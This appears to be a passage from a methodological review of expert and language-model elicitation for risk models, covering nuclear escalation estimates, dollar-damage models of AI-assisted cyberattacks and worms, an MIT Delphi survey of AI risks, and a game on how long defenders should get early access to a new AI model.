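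In one China scenario, the highest estimate of that chance was about 9% and the lowest was twenty orders of magnitude smaller. The estimates varied too much to show whether crises with one country were more dangerous than crises with another. The participants' type of expertise did not explain the variation.

Participants' views of how escalation works explain some of the differences between their estimates. Each participant tended to favour one path to all-out war, which on average accounted for 70–75% of the probability that person gave to such a war. Participants favoured between five and eight different paths in every scenario. In one North Korean scenario, a participant was almost certain that any all-out war would begin with a direct jump from the initial crisis to an attack on a US state, while another was certain that it would pass every threshold in turn. Participants also disagreed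 about whether the original quarrel would still matter after the first nuclear explosion. One gave all four North Korean crises the same odds of escalating further after that point, while another expected the odds to differ.

Kwong and colleagues conclude that the spread reflects real disagreement about escalation, not an artefact of their method. This is only partly convincing, because multiplication magnifies differences. Someone who puts each of the five steps at 10% gets a final probability of one in 100,000, while someone who puts each at 1% gets one in ten billion. If the second person had also allowed a one in 100,000 chance of jumping straight to the end, the two totals would be almost identical. Participants did not have to consider such jumps, and some still struggled with conditional probabilities after being taught about them. The lowest totals may therefore be low because participants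 left out possibilities. Asking them at the end for the overall chance of all-out war would have exposed many of these cases.

The step-by-step answers were more useful for sensitivity analysis. The study calculated how much a 1% cut in each step's probability would reduce the chance of all-out war. If every path to all-out war passes through a step, the reduction is 1%, however likely the war is. People who disagree enormously about its total probability can therefore still agree on which steps matter. The rankings were similar in all three workshops, with the last three steps of the ladder at the top. Some of this agreement was inevitable, because most participants expected a war to pass through those steps.

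The ranking doesn't show how to make a step less likely. When told which step mattered most in their own estimates, participants often struggled to suggest a measure that would affect it. Kwong and colleagues see more promise in preventing early nuclear alerts, which also ranked fairly high and have happened before.

### Whether long-range forecasts can be checked

Most evidence of forecasting skill, including the superforecasters' records, comes from questions that resolve within months. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* tested forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, whose outcomes were known by 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues asked a total of 47 people in 1988 and 1997 which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and in 1997 they also asked which borders would change.

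Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it more accurately than other well-educated forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.03 compared with 0.06. A formula that gave every country the actual rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance, scored 0.07. Over 25 years, the specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists did no better than the others, scoring 0.10 compared with 0.09.

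The proliferation result rests on 15 specialists and only three countries that changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues treated 126 combinations of country and period as independent when they tested its significance, but many of these combinations share the same few events. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. The test is a reason to consult proliferation specialists about who will build a bomb, which depends on visible things such as weapons programmes and threats from neighbours. It gives much weaker support to anyone's estimate of the probability of nuclear war.

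The participants in 1997 also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists' averages were 5% over 10 years, 11% over 25, 29% over 50 and 40% over 100, which all imply an annual risk between 0.5% and 0.7%. The others' answers imply 1.4% a year over ten years but only 0.5% over a century, as if they had picked a number for the first decade and then raised it too little. (Williams and colleagues list the 29% as a median, but it is an average. Eleven specialists who had to answer in steps of ten points could not have had a median of 29%.)

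People who thought nuclear deterrence was robust gave lower probabilities of war, so they were bound to score better as long as no war occurred. Their better scores so far are weak evidence that they were right, because even if the true risk had been 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without a war. A decade without an attack is also weak evidence against the Lugar survey's estimates. When Booker and colleagues treated the survey's answers as a starting distribution and updated it for that decade, the average ten-year risk fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

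Waiting until 2045 will not settle the disagreement between specialists and superforecasters. Specialists give a 95% probability that no catastrophe will occur by then, and superforecasters give 99%, so a peaceful outcome would shift the odds towards the superforecasters by only 4%. A catastrophe would shift them towards the specialists by a factor of five. The effects of policies, like those of deterrence, cannot be observed at all.

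Williams and colleagues included questions that resolve in 2026 and 2030, which can serve as seed questions. They also asked participants to predict the median specialist's answers. Earlier research found that scoring participants on such predictions can produce forecasts as accurate as those scored against the truth. For nuclear war, however, this scoring would reward participants for knowing what their colleagues believe, even if those colleagues were all wrong.

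### Pooling the groups or keeping them apart

It is hard to say whether specialists or superforecasters deserve more trust. Specialists know more about nuclear weapons, but people who worry about nuclear war may be more likely to become specialists. Superforecasters have better forecasting records, but on different kinds of questions. Averaging the two groups' medians gives 3%, which is a reasonable input if the model only multiplies one probability by a fixed loss, because the expected loss then depends only on the average probability.

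Pooling experts' estimates is more likely to mislead when several of a model's inputs depend on the same theory. Suppose one expert thinks deterrence is fragile, puts the risk of war at 10% and expects a hotline to cut it by 40%. Another thinks deterrence is robust, puts the risk at 1% and expects the hotline to cut it by 5%. The hotline would reduce the risk by 4 percentage points by the first expert's estimates and 0.05 by the second's, an average of 2.0. An analyst who pooled each input separately would multiply a risk of 5.5% by a cut of 22.5% and get only 1.2 points, missing much of the benefit. Running the model once for each expert avoids this because it keeps each expert's estimates together.

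Separate runs are also better when theories disagree about the direction of an effect. In the Russia workshop, participants who feared that NATO misunderstood Russian intentions wanted better communication, while those who thought NATO was failing to deter Russia wanted stronger threats. If half of a panel expects a military build-up to cut the risk by 30% and the other half expects it to raise the risk by 30%, the pooled effect is zero. A government would wrongly conclude that the build-up hardly matters, instead of finding out which half is right. Kanyako and colleagues kept three groups of energy experts apart for a similar reason. Kwong and colleagues advise decision makers to ask for the individual estimates behind any consensus, and to ask each adviser which path to nuclear war seems most likely.

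Separate runs on each group's estimates sometimes lead to the same decision. Williams and colleagues asked how much giving $500m to a non-profit organisation would raise the chance that governments adopt each policy. For the crisis network, the median estimate rose from 15% to 25% among specialists and from 10% to 18% among superforecasters. Multiplying these increases by each group's median reduction in risk, and counting 10 million deaths per catastrophe, gives 8,500 expected lives saved on the specialists' figures and 800 on the superforecasters'. The cost per life saved is about $59,000 on the specialists' figures and $625,000 on the superforecasters'. These results are rough because they come from multiplying medians, but both costs are well below the several million dollars per life that American regulators commonly accept.

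For the treaty on bomb material, the estimated cost per life saved depends more on how the risk reduction is calculated than on which group's answers are used. With the $500m grant, the specialists' median estimate of the chance of adoption rises from 5% to 6.5%. Their median risk reduction of 0.01 percentage points implies that the grant saves 15 expected lives at $33m each. Multiplying their median relative risk by their median baseline instead gives a reduction of 0.45 points, which implies 675 expected lives saved at about $740,000 each.

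## Damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks, unlike nuclear war, happen every day, so estimates of the damage AI adds can draw on some data. AI developers rarely make such estimates. Most test whether a system has a dangerous capability and add safeguards if it does, without working out how much harm the capability would cause or how much of it the safeguards would prevent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) proposes a way to convert test scores into estimates of damage in dollars. A developer could then say, for example, with 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1bn if a system scores above a certain level. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack. Both papers come from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation.

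### Nine models with the same four factors

Murray and colleagues listed combinations of attacker, target and method. They kept those that were realistic, had been common in the past and seemed likely to benefit from AI. In every model,

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

The last column of the table shows how expected damage changes when attackers have unrestricted use of the best AI of autumn 2025.

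| Attacker | Attack | Expected damage with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Email fraud against smaller firms | Higher (largest rise) |
| Very small criminal group | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| Very small criminal group | Theft and sale of login details | Higher |
| Criminal syndicate | Forcing online services offline | Higher |
| Criminal syndicate | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized firm | Higher |
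| Criminal syndicate | Ransomware against a large firm | Lower |
| State-level institution | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Higher |
| State-level institution | Sabotage of a large electricity company | Higher |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a defence contractor | Lower |

Seven rises out of nine are weak evidence that AI helps attackers in general, because the selection had already excluded attacks that AI seemed unlikely to help.

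The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of success at each stage of the attack, each conditional on success at the stage before. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 categories, such as getting into a network and extracting data. Each model includes the stages whose failure would end the attack. In the model of ransomware against smaller firms, experts later judged six stages. The baseline chances for these stages were 60%, 50%, 70%, 65%, 80% and about 30%, the last being the chance that the victim pays. Their product is about 3%. If each of the six were too high by a tenth of its true value, the product would be 77% too high.

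The baseline assumes that attackers get no real help from AI. Murray and colleagues took its values from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, and one specialist reviewed each model. They concede that reviewers who see a finished model may stay too close to its numbers. The data are also poor, because attackers publicise only their successes and many victims say nothing. Even good figures can go out of date quickly. Criminals using the ransomware service LockBit received an average of about $30,000 in 2024, the year police disrupted it, and about $5,000 in 2025, while the model assumes attackers who aim for about $100,000.

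### Fifty questions for nine experts

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller firms. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The participants followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters led the online discussion between its two rounds.

The questions referred to two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Murray and colleagues chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark and matched every factor in the model to one of the two. The experts then estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given one.

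Each expert had to estimate ten factors for each of five tasks, which made 50 estimates per round. The IDEA format requires four numbers per estimate, so each expert had to give 200 numbers, plus written reasons. Some answers showed signs of strain. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline that AI was supposed to improve on, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

The questions also assumed that an AI that solves a hard task can solve all the easier ones, but real systems don't behave this way. The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. Murray and colleagues added these ranks to get 113. Since the numbers from 1 to 14 add to 105, they treated the system as able to solve the first 14 tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved the 41st. The human panel had not judged the 14th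 task, so Murray and colleagues substituted one that they describe as 13th in difficulty but list as 16th in their table.

### From answers to annual damage

A Bayesian network combines the answers. It is a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others. Each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the values of the quantities pointing to it. Here the arrows run from benchmark results to the factors and from the factors to annual damage.

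Murray and colleagues fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to each expert's answer about a probability. For quantities such as the number of attackers they used a PERT distribution, which stretches the same kind of curve between a lowest value *a* and a highest value *b*. If *m* is the most likely value, its mean is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6.

A PERT curve gives no probability to damage above *b*. This is a drawback because Murray and colleagues themselves expect rare catastrophes to account for much of the total damage.

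Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the factors together. This keeps each expert's view of the attackers intact, as separate runs would have done for the nuclear specialists. The final distribution is in effect a linear pool of nine estimates of annual damage.

Expected damage was generally even higher for an AI able to solve all the chosen tasks. To see which factors were responsible, Murray and colleagues calculated Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. When factors multiply, this amounts to comparing logarithms. If AI tripled the number of attackers and raised the chance of success by half, damage would rise 4.5-fold, and the number of attackers would account for ln 3/ln 4.5, or 73%, of the rise. No factor consistently contributed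 the most across the nine models, and the number of attempts per attacker never did. No single factor explained most of the uncertainty either, according to the δ measure that Bosetti and colleagues used for energy costs.

### Human and simulated experts

For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues used five simulated experts, each a version of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a different professional background. They answered in a single round, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

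The two falls in expected damage may not be real, since both come from these simulated experts. The reason they gave was that AI tools might slow attackers who were already skilled. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which by itself lowers the mean. With a lognormal distribution, reducing σ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the mean by 31% even if the median stays the same.

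Human and simulated experts both estimated the probabilities and quantities in the model of ransomware attacks on smaller firms. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying three quantities that are each 70% lower gives a product that is 97% lower, so fairly similar estimates can lead to very different totals. In some cases, the two groups' estimates of the increase in damage differed by more than a factor of ten. Nobody knows which group was more accurate, but if the humans were, the other eight models probably understate the damage AI adds.

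### Whether splitting the question helps

The best argument for asking experts for so many separate estimates, instead of only total damage, is that the separate estimates show where they disagree. Some panel members thought AI would bring new criminals into the ransomware business. Others replied that the main obstacle for newcomers was getting established criminals to accept them, which takes money and a reputation. A safeguard that withholds technical help would keep newcomers out only if the first group is right.

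The benchmarks were a weaker part of the method. Many of the nine experts found it hard to infer the chance that a victim would pay from an AI's success at coding tasks. The problem is worse for email fraud, which showed the largest rise even though neither benchmark tests the writing of deceptive messages. The simulated experts justified the rise by citing AI's known ability to personalise emails, so the benchmark score probably had little effect on their answer. A controlled trial comparing people's success with and without AI would be better evidence, though Murray and colleagues point out that trials are expensive and cannot test systems that do not exist yet.

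Estimating a total from separate factors also requires knowing how the factors vary together. Suppose the number of attackers and the damage per attack are each equally likely to be one or three times the baseline. Expected damage is then four times the baseline if the two are independent, five times if they are always high or low together, and three times if one is always high when the other is low. They might rise together if large profits attract more criminals. The simulation keeps each expert's answers together, but the experts never said how they thought one factor would affect another.

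These models also hold defences fixed and treat the number of attackers as an input. A government would have to add a model of attackers' choices to find out how attackers would respond to better security. The National Research Council's committee criticised the bioterrorism assessment for much the same reason.

Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets past an AI developer's safeguards. This factor should multiply only the damage that AI adds. If attackers cause $100m of damage without AI and $250m with it, and 40% of them get past the safeguards, expected damage is $160m. Multiplying the whole $250m by 40% would give $100m, which wrongly assumes that the safeguards also prevent 60% of the damage attackers would cause without AI.

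### A simpler model of computer worms

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, cite evidence that splitting a question into parts sometimes improves forecasts, but that simple models usually do as well as complex ones when data are scarce. Their own model, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, is relatively simple. It covers only worms (programs that spread between computers by themselves) that damage data. They estimate that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost about $1bn and $10bn respectively.

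The model has five classes of attacker, from amateurs to leading states. For each class, it multiplies the chance that a randomly chosen member could launch a major worm by the chance that at least one member would be willing to. If the result for class *i* is *p*ᵢ, the expected damage from the first major worm of the year is

[1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₅)] × damage per attack.

Later attacks are left out because the first might improve defences or inspire imitators.

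Survey respondents considered a hypothetical study, rather than a benchmark score, in which AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to do the hardest part of the work within three months. This result is much closer to actual harm than a puzzle score is, but it does not suit the model's multiplication. If ten of these hackers are willing to attack, the model multiplies the 100% chance that at least one is willing by 25%, which gives a 25% chance of an attack. But if each of the ten independently has a 25% chance of being able to do it, the chance that at least one can is 94%. Halstead and Righetti avoid this problem by assuming that all members of a class are equally capable, though they say that in retrospect a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better.

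Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered the first wave of the survey in mid-2025. The second wave, around the end of the year, had 13 superforecasters and four experts. Respondents in the first wave supplied probabilities for the model and also judged the risk directly, so the two methods can be compared. The table gives the median direct answers for 2026.

| | Experts, baseline | Experts, with the AI capability | Superforecasters, baseline | Superforecasters, with the AI capability |
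|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that causes at least $10bn of damage | about 12% | 41% | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | $15bn | $67bn | $10bn | $33bn |

In their direct answers, experts estimate that the capability adds $52bn to expected annual damage, and superforecasters estimate $23bn. The model's estimate is lower, at roughly $1bn to $10bn, partly because the model stops at the first attack. But Halstead and Righetti find even the direct baseline figures implausible, because those figures are about ten times what past losses would suggest.

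Small probabilities of enormous losses explain part of the excess. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1tn and $10tn. If $3tn is typical of that range, this answer adds $3bn to expected damage, nearly a third of the $10bn total. People probably can't distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.02% chance, yet the difference would change expected damage by more than $2bn a year. The proportional effects look more stable, since answers to both direct questions imply that the capability would make the risk three to five times as high.

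The authors, experts and superforecasters all got results of the same order of magnitude from the model. This agreement offers limited reassurance because all three calculations used the authors' range for the damage per attack, $1bn to $150bn. Respondents disagreed a good deal about which class of attacker would be responsible.

That disagreement affects the value of safeguards. Halstead and Righetti asked how two policies would change the risk compared with releasing the AI for anyone to download and modify. One policy kept the AI on the developer's own servers, with safeguards against misuse. The other gave selected defenders access four months before general release. The median respondent in each group expected both policies to reduce the risk, but the estimates varied widely. Respondents generally thought that safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, so how much safeguards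 reduce the risk depends on how much of it those attackers account for.

### A survey that rated risks whole

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked much broader questions in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they ran a three-round Delphi study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which 272 experts rated the severity of whichever of 24 risks they knew about. For each risk, the experts divided probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody would add AI-specific safeguards, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts by governments and organisations. The highest level, catastrophe, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100bn in financial losses.

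Without new safeguards, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With new safeguards, it was still at least 5% for every risk. The average for the combined category of weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%.

These last two figures are the easiest to put into a strategic model. They are equivalent to 4.6% and 2.5% a year, and the mitigation effect is 43%. However, a modeller could not say which safeguards produce that effect or what they cost. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid anchoring the experts on particular numbers, and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

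It is also unclear what harm the probabilities refer to. The category includes biological weapons as well as computer crime, and the examples of catastrophe differ widely in severity. At $5m per life, a million deaths amount to $5tn, fifty times the financial threshold of $100bn. The level below catastrophe covers financial losses only up to $10bn, so a worm that cost $50bn would fit neither level. A model of cyberattacks would need a separate probability for each amount of damage, as in the worm survey.

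A modeller also cannot combine the 24 probabilities into an overall risk. Treating 24 risks of at least 5% as independent would give at least a 71% chance of some catastrophe by 2030, even with safeguards. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference, because they did not ask about the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. For example, competition between AI developers would presumably cause a catastrophe through another risk on the list, such as a dangerous capability released too early.

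The experts also rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how vulnerable various groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it. These ratings cannot serve as costs or payoffs, because they have no unit and a 4 does not mean twice as much as a 2. They could still help a modeller choose the players in a game. The experts considered users and the public most vulnerable, and held developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible. A game that counted only the developers' own losses would therefore leave out much of the harm.

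### How fast the estimates age

Murray and colleagues ran their simulations in October 2025, and the best AI results they used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. OpenAI's GPT-4o had solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. The BountyBench score was out of date because the public ranking did not yet include newer systems. Murray and colleagues think this probably led them to underestimate what the best AI of the time could add.

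Higher scores are a reason to revise the estimated chances of success, but they are much weaker evidence about how many criminals would use such an AI or how much damage each attack would do.

Murray and colleagues designed their estimates to stay usable as AI improves. An analyst can move to a harder benchmark task and use the values the experts gave for it. This works only up to the hardest task on the list. Beyond that, experts would have to give estimates for harder tasks, and another study would take weeks or months.

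In the worm survey, the median expert expected AI to reach the imagined level of capability in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti thought both dates already looked conservative when they published their report in 2026. Anthropic had asked its model Claude Opus 4.6 to write working attacks for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. A later model, Claude Mythos, produced 181 working attacks in the same tests. Halstead and Righetti did not think that AI had reached the imagined level, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, but they found it hard to rule out that such a version would reach it.

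A wrong arrival date for an AI capability can distort a model as much as a wrong estimate of the damage it causes. Suppose a cyberattack capability adds $5bn of damage a year. In a model that runs to the end of 2031, the total is $5bn if the capability arrives at the start of 2031, but $25bn if it arrives at the start of 2027.

A modeller who uses the worm survey should therefore move its dates earlier, but has no equivalent reason to raise its estimate of the damage once AI has the capability. Defenders can use the same AI to find and repair flaws, and better test scores do not show which side will gain more. The survey may have set its dates too late and its baseline damage too high, far above the historical record.

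## When to release an AI model: a game with estimates from language models

Respondents to the worm survey expected less risk if selected defenders got a new AI system four months before everyone else. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (July 2026), Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues try to calculate how long such a head start should last, using a game between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The game's most influential inputs come from an LLM panel, a set of language-model instances that answer as different experts.

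### A race between a patch and an exploit

The lab moves first. It can release the AI to the defender and the attacker at once, give it to the defender some weeks earlier, or withhold it from both. The two then compete over one or more software flaws for 48 weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users install gradually. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, which is a working attack on it. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also build an exploit by comparing the old and new versions of the software to see what was repaired.

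Each side attempts one step per round, with a chance of success that depends on which AI it has. An attacker with an exploit can do one unit of damage per round, reduced by the share of users who have installed the patch. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses, and each side sees the other's progress, so a computer can solve the game by working backwards from the last round. The lab chooses the policy with the highest value of

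defender's welfare − cost of delay per round × rounds of delay.

Welfare is a negative number here, made up of the expected damage and a small cost for each of the defender's actions.

### Where the inputs came from

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who install a shipped patch each round | 11% | Measured: companies take 63 days on average to repair a flaw |
| Length of the game | 48 rounds | Chosen |
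| Number of flaws | 1 to 3 | Chosen |
| Damage per round from an unpatched flaw | 1 | Unit of measurement |
| Lab's cost of delay per round | 0 to 0.5 (0.05 in the main results) | Swept over a range |
| Defender's cost per action | 0 to 1.3 (0.05 in the main results) | Swept over a range |
| Five chances of success | 4% to 37% | Elicited from an LLM panel |

Only the first input rests on field data. The elicited inputs came from five instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, in the roles of a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Their source material was benchmark results, data on how fast attackers exploit new patches, and the developers' own reports on each AI. The next table gives their average estimates for five successive AI models. The last two columns, calculated from those averages, show how long each side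 would take on a single flaw if both had the same AI. The average number of rounds for a step is one divided by its chance of success, so a step with a 20% chance takes five rounds. The expected time is the sum of these averages, plus a round for shipping the patch.

| AI model | Find flaw | Write exploit | Build exploit from patch | Write patch | Test patch | Rounds to exploit | Rounds to shipped patch |
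|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7% | 4% | 6% | 9% | 12% | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| o4-mini | 12% | 7% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17% | 12% | 15% | 22% | 28% | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 14% | 17% | 24% | 29% | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 31% | 26% | 29% | 31% | 37% | 7.1 | 10.2 |

Landolt and colleagues assume that the attacker finishes first because the defender has more steps to complete. By the panel's figures, the attacker finishes first only with the three newest models. With GPT-4o or o4-mini, the defender's higher chance of success at each step more than makes up for the extra steps.

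The table does explain the paper's main finding that defenders gain little when both sides get a better AI. If both switch from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, the attacker's lead grows from about 1.5 rounds to 3. If only the defender switches, it finishes 1.5 rounds ahead. In the full game with two flaws, switching both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos barely changes the defender's welfare (from −13.79 to −13.22), while the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34.

 

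Giving defenders a head start does much better. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos with two flaws, the best policy gives defenders the new AI 24 rounds (168 days) before attackers. This improves welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate release and costs the lab 24 × 0.05 = 1.2. If attackers never got Mythos during the game, the improvement would be 3.75, so a 24-week head start achieves 93% of the possible benefit.

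The conversion from benchmark scores to weekly chances is a weak point. A benchmark measures success at a task that an AI may attempt many times a week, but the game allows only one attempt per step per round. If attackers could make a fresh attempt every day, a 26% chance of writing an exploit would rise to 88% over a week. Landolt and colleagues warn that rounds match calendar time only approximately.

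### Morris screening

Before running the panel, Landolt and colleagues checked which of the five chances affect the game most. They used a method from Max Morris's 1991 paper *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, which deals with models that have many inputs and are too complicated to analyse with algebra.

The analyst picks a random starting value for every input and runs the model, then changes one input by a fixed step, runs the model again, and divides the change in the output by the size of the step. The result is called an elementary effect. Keeping that change, the analyst moves a second input, and so on until each input has moved once. The analyst then repeats the whole sequence from other random starting points, usually 5 to 50 according to UQpy's *Morris Screening*, a software manual. Five inputs need six runs per starting point, or 30 to 300 runs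 in total. Variance-based measures usually need far more.

Two numbers summarise the *r* effects, *e*₁ to *e*ᵣ, of each input:

μ* = (1/*r*) Σ |*e*ᵢ| and σ = the standard deviation of the *e*ᵢ.

μ* measures how much the input matters. It uses absolute values because an input that raises the output in some places and lowers it in others could otherwise average zero. σ shows whether the effect depends on the starting point.

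In the first game of this report, for example, expected damage is *L* times the chance of an attack times the chance that it succeeds. When the chance of success is 0.3, raising the chance of an attack from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.06*L*, an effect of 0.3*L* per unit. When the chance of success is 0.7, raising the chance of an attack from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 0.14*L*, an effect of 0.7*L* per unit. For these two effects, μ* is 0.5*L* and σ is 0.2*L*. The effects differ because the two inputs are multiplied together, which is an interaction. But σ would also be above zero if the output were nonlinear in one input with no interaction, and the method does not distinguish between these cases.

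In the release game, the chances of testing and writing a patch had the largest effects on attack success and on the defender's welfare. Among the attacker's skills, writing an exploit mattered most and building one from a patch mattered least. σ was about as large as μ*, so the effect of improving one skill depends heavily on the other inputs.

The screening left out the inputs that Landolt and colleagues chose themselves and the output that a lab would care about most, the length of the head start. One of those inputs is the number of flaws. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start falls from 24 weeks to 12. The game becomes too large to solve with more than a few flaws, but Mozilla, which had early access to Mythos, found and fixed 271 in Firefox before the public release.

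### What "80% to 95% of draws" means

To test the result, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 sets of chances for each step from one AI model to the next, using the panel's averages and the standard deviation among its five members. For each set, they solved the game with one flaw.

| New release | Draws in which a head start was best | Median head start, in rounds | Middle 80% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
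| GPT-4o to o4-mini | 87% | 25 | 8–36 |
| o4-mini to Opus 4.5 | 85% | 19 | 9–25 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 80% | 11 | 2–15 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 95% | 12 | 9–15 |

These percentages are the share of draws in which some head start, however short, beat the alternatives. They are not the probability that early access is the right policy, because the draws varied only the elicited chances. The lab's loss from delay, the installation rate and the rules of the game stayed fixed. Under those rules, the AI never leaks to attackers and no rival lab releases a similar one. If a rival did release one after 12 weeks, the lab would lose 0.6 over the last 12 weeks of a 24-week head start without protecting anyone.

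The standard deviations are a doubtful measure of uncertainty because all five panellists were the same language model, GPT-5.1. They measure how much its answers vary from one role to another. If GPT-5.1 overrates AI at testing patches, all five panellists will probably do so, and the standard deviations will not reflect the error. The draws therefore understate the uncertainty that comes from errors the panellists share.

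Drawing every input independently causes the opposite problem. The game assumes that a new AI is at least as good as the old one at every step, but independent draws can violate this assumption. The panel's figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are nearly the same. If the draws followed bell curves with the reported spreads, only about 12% of them would make the newer model at least as good on all five skills. For the step to Mythos, the figure is about 50%. There is no point in withholding an AI that makes attackers worse, so some of the 20% of draws that went against a head start for Opus 4.6 probably describe a release that could not happen. Drawing each panellist's estimates for both models together would have avoided much of this problem.

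No panel estimated the cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues found no public data on it, so they tried a range of costs in an invented case where every chance of success rose from 64% to 74%. Within one band of costs, the best head start lasted for only part of the game. They set the cost at 0.05, inside that band, which made a limited head start a likely result from the beginning. They report that with the elicited chances, early access remained best at every cost they examined, so the choice of cost affects the length of the head start more than the case for having one.

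A lab could check the cost of 0.05 against its own accounts. It means a week's delay costs the lab a twentieth of the damage an attacker does in a week with an unpatched flaw. If that damage is $10m, the delay costs $500,000 a week. The 24-week head start would still be better than immediate release at any cost up to 0.145, or $1.45m a week, and a shorter one might still be better at higher costs. These figures are for a lab that cares about damage to others as much as about its own losses. At a cost of 0.05, a lab that counted less than about a third of the damage would prefer immediate release to a 24-week head start.

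### Testing panels of language models

Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz, two of the paper's authors, developed the elicitation procedure. They published it with tests in February 2026 and later extended the tests. The simulated experts answer in two Delphi rounds, with a neutral summary of the first round in between.

Nobody can check the answers that such panels are meant to supply, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested them on quantities with known values. The panels estimated an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark from a description of the agent and other agents' scores. Across three benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. On Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles used in the cyber risk models, the average error was 4.5 percentage points for panels of GPT-5.1 and 4.9 for panels of Claude Opus 4.1. When the same models had to recall the scores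 without this evidence, their errors rose to 18.9 and 13.4 points, so memory does not explain the good results. Estimates also got worse as Lorenz and Fritz removed information.

They then repeated studies that had used human experts. In one study, two human panels had estimated the chance that people with AI help would succeed in developing malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by an average of 5 points, while the two human panels differed by 16.6. GPT-5.1 must therefore have been at least 11.6 points away from the second panel, so its agreement with the first doesn't prove that its estimates were accurate.

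The results of the repeated ransomware study were less reassuring. The table shows the median estimates for an AI that could solve the hardest of the chosen tasks.

| | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives about 8,400 attempts for GPT-5.1 and 158,000 for Opus 4.1. Both panels cited the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, so their written reasons did not explain the difference. GPT-5.1 was much closer to the humans, which supports using it in the release game. But the two language models differ so much that the spread within one of them is a poor guide to the possible error.

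The panellists' roles added little variety either. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced all five with identical superforecasters in the malware study, the average estimates moved by only 3 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1.

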